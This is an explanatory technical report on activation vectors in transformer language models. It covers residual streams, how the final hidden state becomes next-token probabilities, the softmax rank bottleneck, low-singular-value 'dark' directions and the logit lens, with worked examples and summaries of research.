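# Activation vectors in language models: what they are, how they produce the next token, and how they are used to study a model

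## What is an activation vector, and where in the model is it taken?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To compute those probabilities, it first computes many intermediate values, grouped into lists of fixed length. An activation vector is one of these lists, made up of the numbers the network computes at one place for one input. A typical list has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about 7,000 in the biggest open models of 2026.

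The text affects the output only through these vectors, so they must encode any information about a passage that shapes the prediction, such as its language, its grammar, or who is speaking. Nobody designed this encoding, and the individual numbers have no labels. Interpretability research, which tries to find out how trained networks produce their outputs, therefore mainly studies activation vectors. Researchers train classifiers on them, translate them into words, and change them while the model runs to see what happens. But a model computes hundreds or thousands of them for a single sentence, and a finding about one may not hold for the one next to it. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the transformer, the design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use.

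### From a sentence to a grid of vectors

A good model continues the words "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The example comes from *Week 1*, the first unit of Northeastern University's 2026 course on interpretability.

The first step is to cut the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built it by starting from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merging frequent sequences, so that common words are single tokens and rare ones are split into several. Suppose each word in this text is one token, so there are four tokens.

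The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The length of a row is the width of the model, usually written *d*. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sentence is now four vectors of 1,600 numbers each.

Much of the network's later computation, and much of the research on it, consists of comparing vectors. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 0), it is 3×2 + 4×0 = 6. Dividing the dot product by the length of the second vector, 2, gives the projection, 3, which is how far the first vector extends along the direction of the second. Dividing the projection by the length of the first vector, 5, gives the cosine, 0.6. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to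 −1 for opposite directions.

At the fourth position, the starting vector encodes only the word "the" and its place in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with no layers between input and output could at best reproduce the statistics of which token follows which, such as that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". The word "the" doesn't indicate a trumpet, so attention has to bring information about Miles Davis from the first two positions to the fourth.

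Each layer of a transformer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward network). The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the computation of one head. It multiplies the vector $x_j$ at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value, each much shorter than the original. For position *i*, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to *i*, and divides by the square root of the keys' length. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix maps back to the full width:

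$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that later text cannot affect the vectors at earlier positions. For example, the vectors at "Miles" are the same whether the next word is "Davis" or "away".

The MLP block works on the vector at one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function $g$ to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to return to the original width: $\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The entries of the longer list, after $g$ is applied, are called neurons.

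Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. If $h_l$ is the vector at some position before layer *l*, then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything that the layer contributes: the attention output, plus the MLP output that the network computes once it has added the attention output. (The notation hides two details. $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, through attention, and in modern models each block first rescales its own copy of the input to a standard size.) With a width of three, the arithmetic might go like this. The vector is (2, −1, 0). The attention block adds (0, 1, 3), which makes (2, 0, 3). The MLP block adds (−2, 0, 1), which makes (0, 0, 4).

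Elhage and colleagues named the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds remains available to every later one unless something cancels it, as happened to the 2 in the toy example. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, but they only suggested this and did not test it.

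The residual stream at the boundary between two layers is also called a hidden state. Every layer processes every token position and produces a new sum at each, so the hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer boundary and a column for each position. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so each position has 49 hidden states counting the starting vector, and the four tokens of the example have 196 in total. Each column also produces a prediction. As the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist explained in *interpreting GPT* (2020), the outputs are one position ahead of the inputs, so the column at "Davis" predicts the token after "Davis". The model computes this prediction from the last hidden state in the column, using a matrix called the unembedding and another softmax.

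### Models with a different residual path

The plain sum describes GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, but it no longer describes all leading open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it carries four residual streams side by side. Its update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ is a stack of four vectors. $A_l$ combines them into the single vector that the layer takes as input, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the four, and $B_l$ mixes the four vectors as they bypass the layer. Each position therefore has four vectors at each depth, compared with one in GPT-2.

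How much this matters depends on whether the four streams are near-copies of each other. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The streams are identical at the first attention block, with a cosine of 1.0. From the second layer on, the average cosine between pairs is 0.404, so they point in clearly different directions. A typical block also draws on only about two of the four streams. The first two dominate most blocks in the lower half of the network, and the other two dominate most blocks in the upper half. Saving a single stream as "the hidden state" would therefore miss a good part of the layers' input.

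Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, departs from the sum in another way. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and a method named Attention Residuals. In the full form of this method, the input to each block is a weighted average of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, with weights that the model computes for each token (*Dual Attention Residuals*, 2026). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* contrasts this method, which connects the residual path across layers, with DeepSeek's, which makes the path wider.

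According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. This is one reason to check which model a result comes from. Another is that researchers still often study older and smaller models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026) covers seven models, including the largest version of GPT-2.

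### Where researchers take the vector

Researchers usually use the hidden state as the activation vector, but they can also copy the numbers from other places in a layer.

| Place | What the numbers are | Entries per position, largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far | 1,600 |
| Attention output | What one layer's attention block adds | 1,600 |
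| MLP neurons | The values inside one MLP block, after its non-linear function | 6,400 |
| MLP output | What one layer's MLP block adds | 1,600 |

The residual stream is a running total, and each block's output is a single contribution to it. A vector taken from the stream after layer 30 may encode that the sentence is about a musician without showing whether layer 2 or layer 29 added that information. The separate block outputs are better for finding out which layer added it. Elhage and colleagues also expected vectors from the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, because far more neurons communicate through the stream than it has entries. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so they point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

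Neurons also differ from the residual stream in how rotation affects them. In principle, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every connected matrix to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no particular reason for entry 37 of a hidden state to mean anything by itself. This doesn't work for neurons, because the function *g* acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change the result. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that single neurons are more likely than single entries of other vectors to have a meaning of their own, though the argument does not show that any given neuron has one.

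Researchers also choose the layer and position from which to take a vector. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses only the outputs of whole layers, and only at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from that vector. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* takes vectors at the full stop, at five depths from the first layer to the last. A claim such as "the model encodes tense" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and position.

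All of these vectors are activations, which are different from weights. Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The model computes activations when it runs on a text, so they differ from one text to another. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the two in separate tables, as "weights" and "states". In Pythia-70m, the small model that paper uses to illustrate the sizes, the embedding matrix alone holds 50,304 × 512 weights, while the hidden state at one position is a list of 512 activations. Despite their name, the "attention weights" $a_{ij}$ are activations, because the model computes them anew for each text.

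Input embeddings are the vectors most easily confused with hidden states. The row for "bank" in the embedding matrix is part of the model's weights and is identical in "river bank" and "savings bank". The vectors for the two uses first differ in the first layer, when attention brings in information from the neighbouring word. Many authors also use "embedding" for hidden states, and Valer and colleagues use it for the one after the last layer. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoided that usage because the vector at a given position often holds information about tokens other than the one at that position. It is safer to use "input embedding" for the row of the matrix and "hidden state" for what the layers produce.

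### Recording and overwriting

The software that runs a model normally discards most activations once they have been used, but interpretability libraries keep them. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a page from the code of one widely used library, includes an example with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and a tiny model of eight layers and width 64. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the scores for the next token and a dictionary of all the stored activations, under names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream before the first layer. Selecting the last token gives nine vectors of 64 numbers, one per hidden state.

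The "hook" in that name is a function that the software calls whenever the computation reaches a certain point, passing it the array of numbers there. If the function only saves a copy, the run continues as before. It can also return a different array, which the rest of the network then uses. The replacement might be a vector from another sentence, zeros, or the original plus some chosen vector. The change affects later layers at the same position and, through attention, later positions. Earlier layers and earlier positions stay the same. The weights do not change either, so the replacement does not carry over to the next run.

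An overwrite can change only part of an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an overwrite that uses two chosen vectors, each associated with a word. The researchers measure how far the activation extends along each vector, swap the two values, and write the result back. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. If the output then changes, the swapped part must have influenced it, which recording alone could not establish.

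Both operations require access to the model itself. An outside researcher who can only send text to a company's service cannot see the activations, so most published work uses models with public weights, except for what companies publish about their own models.

### "Representation" and "feature"

The word "representation" was used for neural networks long before transformers. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted two ways for a network to represent things. It could devote one unit to each thing, or it could use a pattern of activity over many units, with every unit taking part in many patterns. They called the second a distributed representation. Language researchers later applied the idea to words by learning a fixed list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Radford and colleagues describe how systems first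 used these word vectors as inputs, then used the context-dependent vectors of recurrent networks, which process text one word after another, and finally used whole stacks of attention layers. A hidden state belongs to one occurrence of a word in one text, so it doesn't have to cover both rivers and savings, as a word vector for "bank" does.

The term "representation" is now used loosely. Ferrando and colleagues use it interchangeably with "activation", and Valer and colleagues use it for hidden states at any layer. It is more useful to define a representation narrowly, as an activation vector viewed as carrying information about the text or the model's own computation. Calling a vector a representation should not be taken to imply that the model uses that information.

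"Feature" is more confusing because it has two established senses, and this field uses both. In statistics and machine learning, a feature is an input to a classifier. If someone trains a classifier on hidden states from GPT-2, its features are the 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. In interpretability, a feature is a property that the vector encodes, such as the text being in French, and Ferrando and colleagues define it this way. The sentence "the classifier uses 1,600 features" is true in the first sense and probably false in the second. To avoid this ambiguity, this report calls the encoded property a "concept", and calls a fixed vector along which a concept is said to vary a "direction". It uses "feature" only in the term "dictionary feature", which means one entry in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few such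 entries.

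## How does the last activation vector become next-token probabilities?

After the last layer, each token position has one final hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. The model normalises the vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities.

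### From vector to probabilities

Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. With either method, doubling the length of the final hidden state without changing its direction doesn't change the prediction.

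The unembedding has one row per vocabulary token, and each row has as many entries as the hidden state. The dot product of the normalised vector with a token's row is that token's logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes them all positive, and divides each result by the total. Valer and colleagues write this as a single formula. With $x$ for the text so far, $h$ for the normalised final hidden state and $u_y$ for the row of token $y$,

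$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}$$

Suppose a model has a width of three and a vocabulary of four tokens, and $h$ is (2, 1, 0). The table shows the logits and probabilities for this vector and for (2, 1, 1), which adds 1 to the third entry.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Logit | Probability | Logit after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
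| cup | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.38 |
| glass | (1, 0.8, 0.4) | 2.8 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| bowl | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 |
| the | (0, −1, 0.5) | −1 | 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.01 |

The exponentials of the first four logits are about 20.1, 16.4, 2.7 and 0.4, which add up to 39.6. Dividing 20.1 by 39.6 gives "cup" a probability of 0.51. After the change, "glass" becomes more likely than "cup". The logit of "cup" is still 3, but its probability has dropped to 0.38 because the other logits went up. A token's logit alone therefore doesn't determine its probability.

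What does have a meaning is the difference between two logits. If one divides the formula for token *a* by the formula for token *b*, the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = h \cdot u_a - h \cdot u_b = h \cdot (u_a - u_b)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two tokens. In the example, the log-odds of "cup" over "glass" are 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, so "cup" is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, times as probable. The right side shows which changes to $h$ affect these odds. The rows for "cup" and "glass" differ by (0, 0.2, −0.4), so adding 1 to the third entry of $h$ lowers the log-odds by 0.4. Adding 1 to the first entry raises both logits equally, so the odds don't change.

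Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If each logit goes up by 5, every exponential is multiplied by $e^5$, and so is their sum, so each exponential's share of the sum stays the same. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix doesn't change the predictions either, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount. Researchers therefore often subtract the average row before analysing the matrix, which they call centring.

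Multiplying the logits does change the prediction. Many applications divide them by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds of "cup" over "glass" fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and at very high temperatures all tokens become almost equally likely.

### The rank limit

In the toy model, three log-odds determine the whole distribution over four tokens, and the three entries of $h$ are enough to set them all freely. With a fifth token there would be four log-odds, and three entries could not set them all freely. Real models have far more log-odds than entries. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical widths of 768 to 8,192. The largest GPT-2 has 50,256 log-odds and 1,600 entries.

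*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) argues from this mismatch that the usual output layer cannot model language properly. The argument uses a table with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log-probability in each cell. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. A model's table of logits is the product of its hidden states and its unembedding, so that table's rank is at most the width *d*. Converting logits to log-probabilities adds at most one to the rank. If the rank of the true table is greater than *d* + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are.

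The argument depends on the true table having a high rank, which nobody can check directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues gave two reasons to believe it. First, the next word often depends heavily on context. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. Second, if the rank were low, every distribution could be produced by scaling and adding the same few hundred basic patterns, and they knew of no concept in linguistics that corresponds to such patterns. They also built an alternative output layer that computes several softmax distributions from several vectors and averages the probabilities. (Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not help, since the result is again one vector with *d* entries.) On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, a recurrent network with this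 output layer lowered test perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is.

A single vector $h$ cannot produce every possible set of next-token probabilities. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) uses the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose rows form a parallelogram in which the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as the logits of "queen" and "man", whatever $h$ is, so the product of the first two probabilities equals the product of the other two. The model therefore cannot give "king" and "woman" a probability of 0.49 each, even if the text calls for it. The probabilities of "queen" and "man" would have to multiply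 to about 0.24, but they can add up to at most 0.02.

Later results suggest that the limit matters less than the rank argument implies. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token the right probability in every context, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to the top *m* tokens and show that even a random unembedding can produce accurate probabilities for fairly large *m*. So the errors forced by the rank limit can fall mostly on tokens the model would hardly ever produce. A trained matrix can still contain awkward arrangements such as the parallelogram, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that the bottleneck partly impedes models in practice. But the bottleneck seems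 to be a minor problem for the likely tokens, which are the ones most studies look at.

The rank limit can also be detected from a model's outputs alone. Among the lists of log-probabilities collected for many prompts, only about *d* are linearly independent. The forum post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains how Finlayson and colleagues used this limit to infer the width of models whose makers keep it secret.

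Godey and Artzi think the main damage happens in training. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each number changed slightly. The gradient for the logits has one entry per vocabulary token, and the unembedding reduces it to *d* entries as it passes back to the earlier layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, this step removes 95 to 99% of the gradient's length. To see whether this slows learning, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same layers but limited the rank of the output matrix to different values, from 32 to 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed a sixteenth of the training text to match the final error of the model with rank 32.

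Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that a low-rank output matrix also restricts which logits the model can produce, so the experiment mixes two causes. Murugan kept the ordinary logits and lowered the rank only of the gradient sent back to the layers. Halving the gradient's rank raised the validation loss by 0.059, while halving the output matrix's rank raised it by 0.180. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the layers still trains the unembedding, and removing it from that update did more harm than any other intervention in the smaller of the two models. Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models. The output matrix does compress the gradient, but it isn't yet clear that this does much harm.

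### One matrix or two

The unembedding has the same shape as the embedding matrix at the model's input. Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Others learn two separate matrices.

Tying saves a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two matrices hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B. The Qwen3 family ties the matrices only in its smaller models, those with up to 4 billion parameters. Its models with 8 billion or more keep them separate, as do Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

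A tied matrix serves as both the input embedding and the unembedding, and Lopardo and colleagues found that training fits it mostly to the unembedding role. They compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open model, one tied and one untied. Separately trained models arrange their vectors differently, so the researchers first fitted the best linear map between each pair of matrices, then measured the average cosine between the two vectors for each token. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 with its input embeddings. The likely reason is that gradients from the output side are stronger. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, they made up about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix.

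Multiplying the input gradients by five moved the matrix in the expected direction, but only slightly. Its cosine with the untied input embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222 after 10,000 steps, and the model did not get consistently better at its tasks. Each comparison also uses single training runs, and the two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data. Guha's survey of dozens of models still fits the overall pattern. In one group, the input embeddings of unrelated tokens point in clearly similar directions, and nearly all the models in that group have tied embeddings.

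In an untied model, "the vector for *bank*" is ambiguous because the token's input row and output row are different vectors. In the untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine between the two rows is 0.012, which is close to a right angle, and even the best linear map raises it only to 0.574. Finding which tokens a hidden state makes likely therefore requires comparing it with the output rows.

### Directions that barely move the logits

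The unembedding doesn't treat all directions of the hidden state equally. A step of length 1 in one direction may change the logits a lot, and a step of the same length in another may hardly change them. The singular value decomposition sorts the directions by this effect. It writes the matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top$$

Here the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and each $a_i$ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per vocabulary token. Moving the hidden state a distance of 1 along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the unembedding amplifies that direction.

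Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, applied this to Meta's LLaMA-2 models. One singular value is far larger than the others, and its direction mostly tracks how frequent a token is. The other values decline slowly until a drop at the end. Cancedda called the space spanned by the last 5% of directions "dark", by analogy with dark matter, because the part of an activation vector that lies in it has little effect on the logits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, whose activation vectors have 5,120 dimensions, the dark space has 256.

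Some of the model's blocks write mostly to this space, and removing the dark part of the residual stream after an early layer raised the model's loss sharply. Cancedda traced this to attention sinks. The weights of an attention head must add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when no position holds useful information. In practice, it then attends mostly to the marker that begins every text. The information it copies from that position should disturb the next prediction as little as possible. The fourth layer's MLP block writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the first position, and the last few layers erase it.

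A swap experiment supported this explanation. Cancedda exchanged the dark parts of hidden states between different texts at the same position. This left the first position unchanged, because its vector is the same in every text, and the loss did not rise sharply. When Cancedda removed the dark part at the first position only, the sharp rise returned. Deleting a quarter of the directions after layer 12 while leaving the dark space intact raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

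### Small movements that change the prediction

The dark part of the final hidden state can no longer serve as a sink, because there are no attention heads after the last layer. But it still matters substantially for the prediction, as Xu (2026) found when testing this in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*.

Xu's argument starts from the log-odds between tokens, which are the differences between their logits. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may give "cup" and "glass" similar probabilities, and a small change in the difference between their logits can reverse which is more likely. The logits of the many thousands of other tokens could change a lot without any visible effect. So there are two ways to measure a change to the final hidden state. The logit distance is the squared length of the change in the centred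 logits. The prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio of each token's old probability to its new one, weighted by the old probabilities.

The toy example already separates the two. Adding 1 to the first entry of $h$ gives a logit distance of 0.69 and a prediction change of 0.010. Adding 1 to the third entry gives a smaller logit distance, 0.51, but a prediction change of 0.044, more than four times as large. The formulas show why. If $\delta_a$ is the change in the logit of token *a* and *V* is the size of the vocabulary, the logit distance *D* and, for small changes, the prediction change *K* are

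$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{a<b} (\delta_a - \delta_b)^2 \qquad\qquad K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a<b} p_a\, p_b\, (\delta_a - \delta_b)^2$$

*D* and *K* both add up how much the log-odds of each pair of tokens changed. *D* counts all pairs equally, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, almost all of the more than one billion pairs consist of implausible next tokens. *K* weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so in practice only the few plausible tokens count.

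Xu studied ten open models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens to predict the next token. Xu then centred the unembedding, sorted its singular directions by singular value into twenty bands of equal size, and took the part of the final hidden state in the bottom band, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. In 1,024 of the documents, Xu replaced that part with its average over the other 512. This removes what is specific to the document in those directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

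Any large change to a hidden state is likely to do some damage, so Xu ran a control. For each document, Xu made the same kind of replacement in eight random subspaces with as many dimensions as the band, and rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-band change. The bottom-band changes moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as the random changes did, depending on the model. Yet they changed the predictions several times as much in every model, for example 3.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times as much in Qwen3-1.7B. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. The predictions also got worse, with the loss on the actual next token rising several times as much as it did under the random changes.

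The excess is specific to the end of the spectrum. Xu divided the prediction change by the logit distance for each of the twenty bands. In most bands, this ratio is between roughly half and twice the ratio for random changes. It rises steeply in the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in all ten models, at 12 to 38 times the random ratio. Small singular values alone cannot produce this rise, because for a single direction the singular value scales both measures by the same factor and cancels from the ratio. The ratio then depends on how much the probable tokens differ along that direction.

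Xu therefore took the two most probable tokens in each document and measured the share of the difference between their rows, $u_a - u_b$, that lies in the bottom band. The expected share for a random direction is 5%. The share for the two leading candidates is several times that, while for two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary it is less than 5%. So the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along these directions, which is why their singular values are small, but the rows for "cup" and "glass" do differ along them. Much of this effect is found among common tokens in general. Pairs chosen by how often the model predicts them have 7 to 11 times the share of random pairs, and the actual candidates have 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of those pairs.

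Several other results fit this account. Extra loss appeared only in documents where the candidates' share was above 5%. Between 85 and 99% of the excess prediction change was a shift between the two candidates or between the pair and all other tokens. Raising the temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens, made the excess disappear. Xu also replaced the bottom-band part of one document with that of another whose top token was the first document's second choice. In nine of the ten models, this moved the odds towards the second choice more than random replacements did. The result for the tenth, Qwen3-8B, was inconclusive.

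Xu offers a possible explanation for why training would put the distinction between "cup" and "glass" where the unembedding is weakest. In theoretical work on simplified models, the part of the output weights that rules out impossible tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that sets the odds among plausible tokens settles at a finite size. If language models behave the same way, the large singular directions would exclude implausible tokens and the small ones would choose among the rest. Xu's data agree with the second half of this idea but do not establish the first.

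The worst-affected tenth of documents accounts for most of the total effect. In the typical document, the bottom-band change raises the loss no more than a random one does. The bottom band matters far more than its effect on the logits would suggest, but it is not the most important overall. Removing the top band raises the loss as much or more in nine of the ten models, because it moves the logits so far. Xu repeated the comparison at other positions, on program code and in two instruction-tuned models, and the result held in 55 of 56 combinations. However, the models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the altered hidden states may never occur naturally.

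Dark directions also affect the prediction indirectly, through normalisation. A long dark vector makes the whole hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else more. This works like a higher temperature and makes the model less confident. Xu cites earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues on "entropy neurons", which write into these directions. About 80% of these neurons' effect comes through normalisation in GPT-2, and about 40% in Pythia. Xu kept the divisor fixed in the main experiment to exclude this indirect effect, and found the same pattern when the model recomputed the divisor.

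A common way to compress a matrix is to drop the directions with the smallest singular values. When Xu dropped 20% of the unembedding's directions this way, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 more than it did after dropping random directions. Dropping the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction raised the loss less than random removal did. A method that minimises the logit error on real hidden states did better still in most models, so the problem is ranking by singular value alone. More generally, two hidden states can be close together and still lead to different predictions.

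### Dark components and the use of context

In the middle layers, the dark space may have a function besides the attention sink. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) altered the dark part of the hidden states at every position except the first. In one test, they gave a model 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Models normally predict the repeated half almost perfectly by copying. When the researchers swapped the dark parts between different sequences over four consecutive layers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the repeated half fell nearly to zero for a wide range of early and middle layers. Copying stayed largely intact in a control that swapped directions from the middle of the spectrum, with enough of them chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text.

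They found a similar contrast in questions about a passage containing a false fact, which a model can answer from either the passage or its own memory. On one such set, Qwen3-8B favored the passage's answer in 88% of cases. This fell to 22% after the researchers shuffled the dark parts among positions in layers 20 to 23, compared with 81% for the control. The shuffling barely affected yes-or-no questions that relied on memory alone. For example, accuracy on facts about cities went from 100% to 99%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effects had the same direction but were much weaker, and the rate on the passage questions fell from 83% to 65%.

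This can be consistent with Cancedda's finding that swapping dark parts at positions other than the first did little harm. Cancedda measured average loss on ordinary text, which can hide damage to a specific ability such as copying. Kuleshova and colleagues also saw little change in that loss in most layers. In addition, a "dark" direction is one that would have little effect on the logits if the model applied the unembedding immediately. Later layers can still use a dark component from the middle of the network and turn it into something that does change the logits.

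Kuleshova and colleagues use the dark part of a hidden state to estimate how much a model relies on the text it is given. They divide the length of the dark part by the length of the whole vector and treat a high ratio as a sign that the model is drawing on the context. Their detector, DarkLens, combines this ratio with an estimate of how much the MLP blocks push the prediction towards stored knowledge, and flags answers that the source text may not support. It beat the other detectors for five of six models on summaries from the XSum dataset, and for all three models tested on a question-answering set. DarkLens needs no extra run of the model, but its users must choose the layer and the size of the dark space using a small set of labelled examples. The ratio can suggest that a model is using the passage, but not which part.

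## What prediction is already present in a middle layer?

All the hidden states at a position have the same number of entries, so the steps that turn the last one into a prediction can run on the earlier ones too. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT*, applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to the hidden state $h_l$ after layer *l*. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped there. The method needs no training. At the last layer it reproduces the model's output exactly, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this for every prompt. The model never outputs the predictions from earlier layers, and researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

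### The logit lens on GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2 with a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Some very early layers gave nonsense such as "Garland". Later guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", it showed "oreceptor" before changing to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", and the model finally settled on a comma, although the right answer was "billion". By the middle of the network, the token that the model would end up choosing was usually already near the top of the ranking.

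An addendum to *interpreting GPT* corrects nostalgebraist's original claim that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Because of GPT-2's weight tying, the lens applied to the starting vector gives back the input token. After one layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input, but this comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the final output. Two readers pointed out that this divergence is not a distance, because its value depends on which distribution is the reference, and they suggested using the input as the reference instead. The jump after the first layer was then far smaller. The input token also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

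The lens can miss information that a layer holds. In another example, the text mentions what people mean when they say "plasma", then continues "Other times, when people say", so the model should copy the word. GPT-2 did predict "plasma", but the lens showed this prediction only in the very last layers. At the first occurrence of "plasma", however, the input token kept a strikingly high rank through the network. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage were not preserved nearly as well. GPT-2 may instead store what it needs for copying in dark directions, as Kuleshova and colleagues' swaps suggest Qwen3-8B does. The lens cannot show information stored there.

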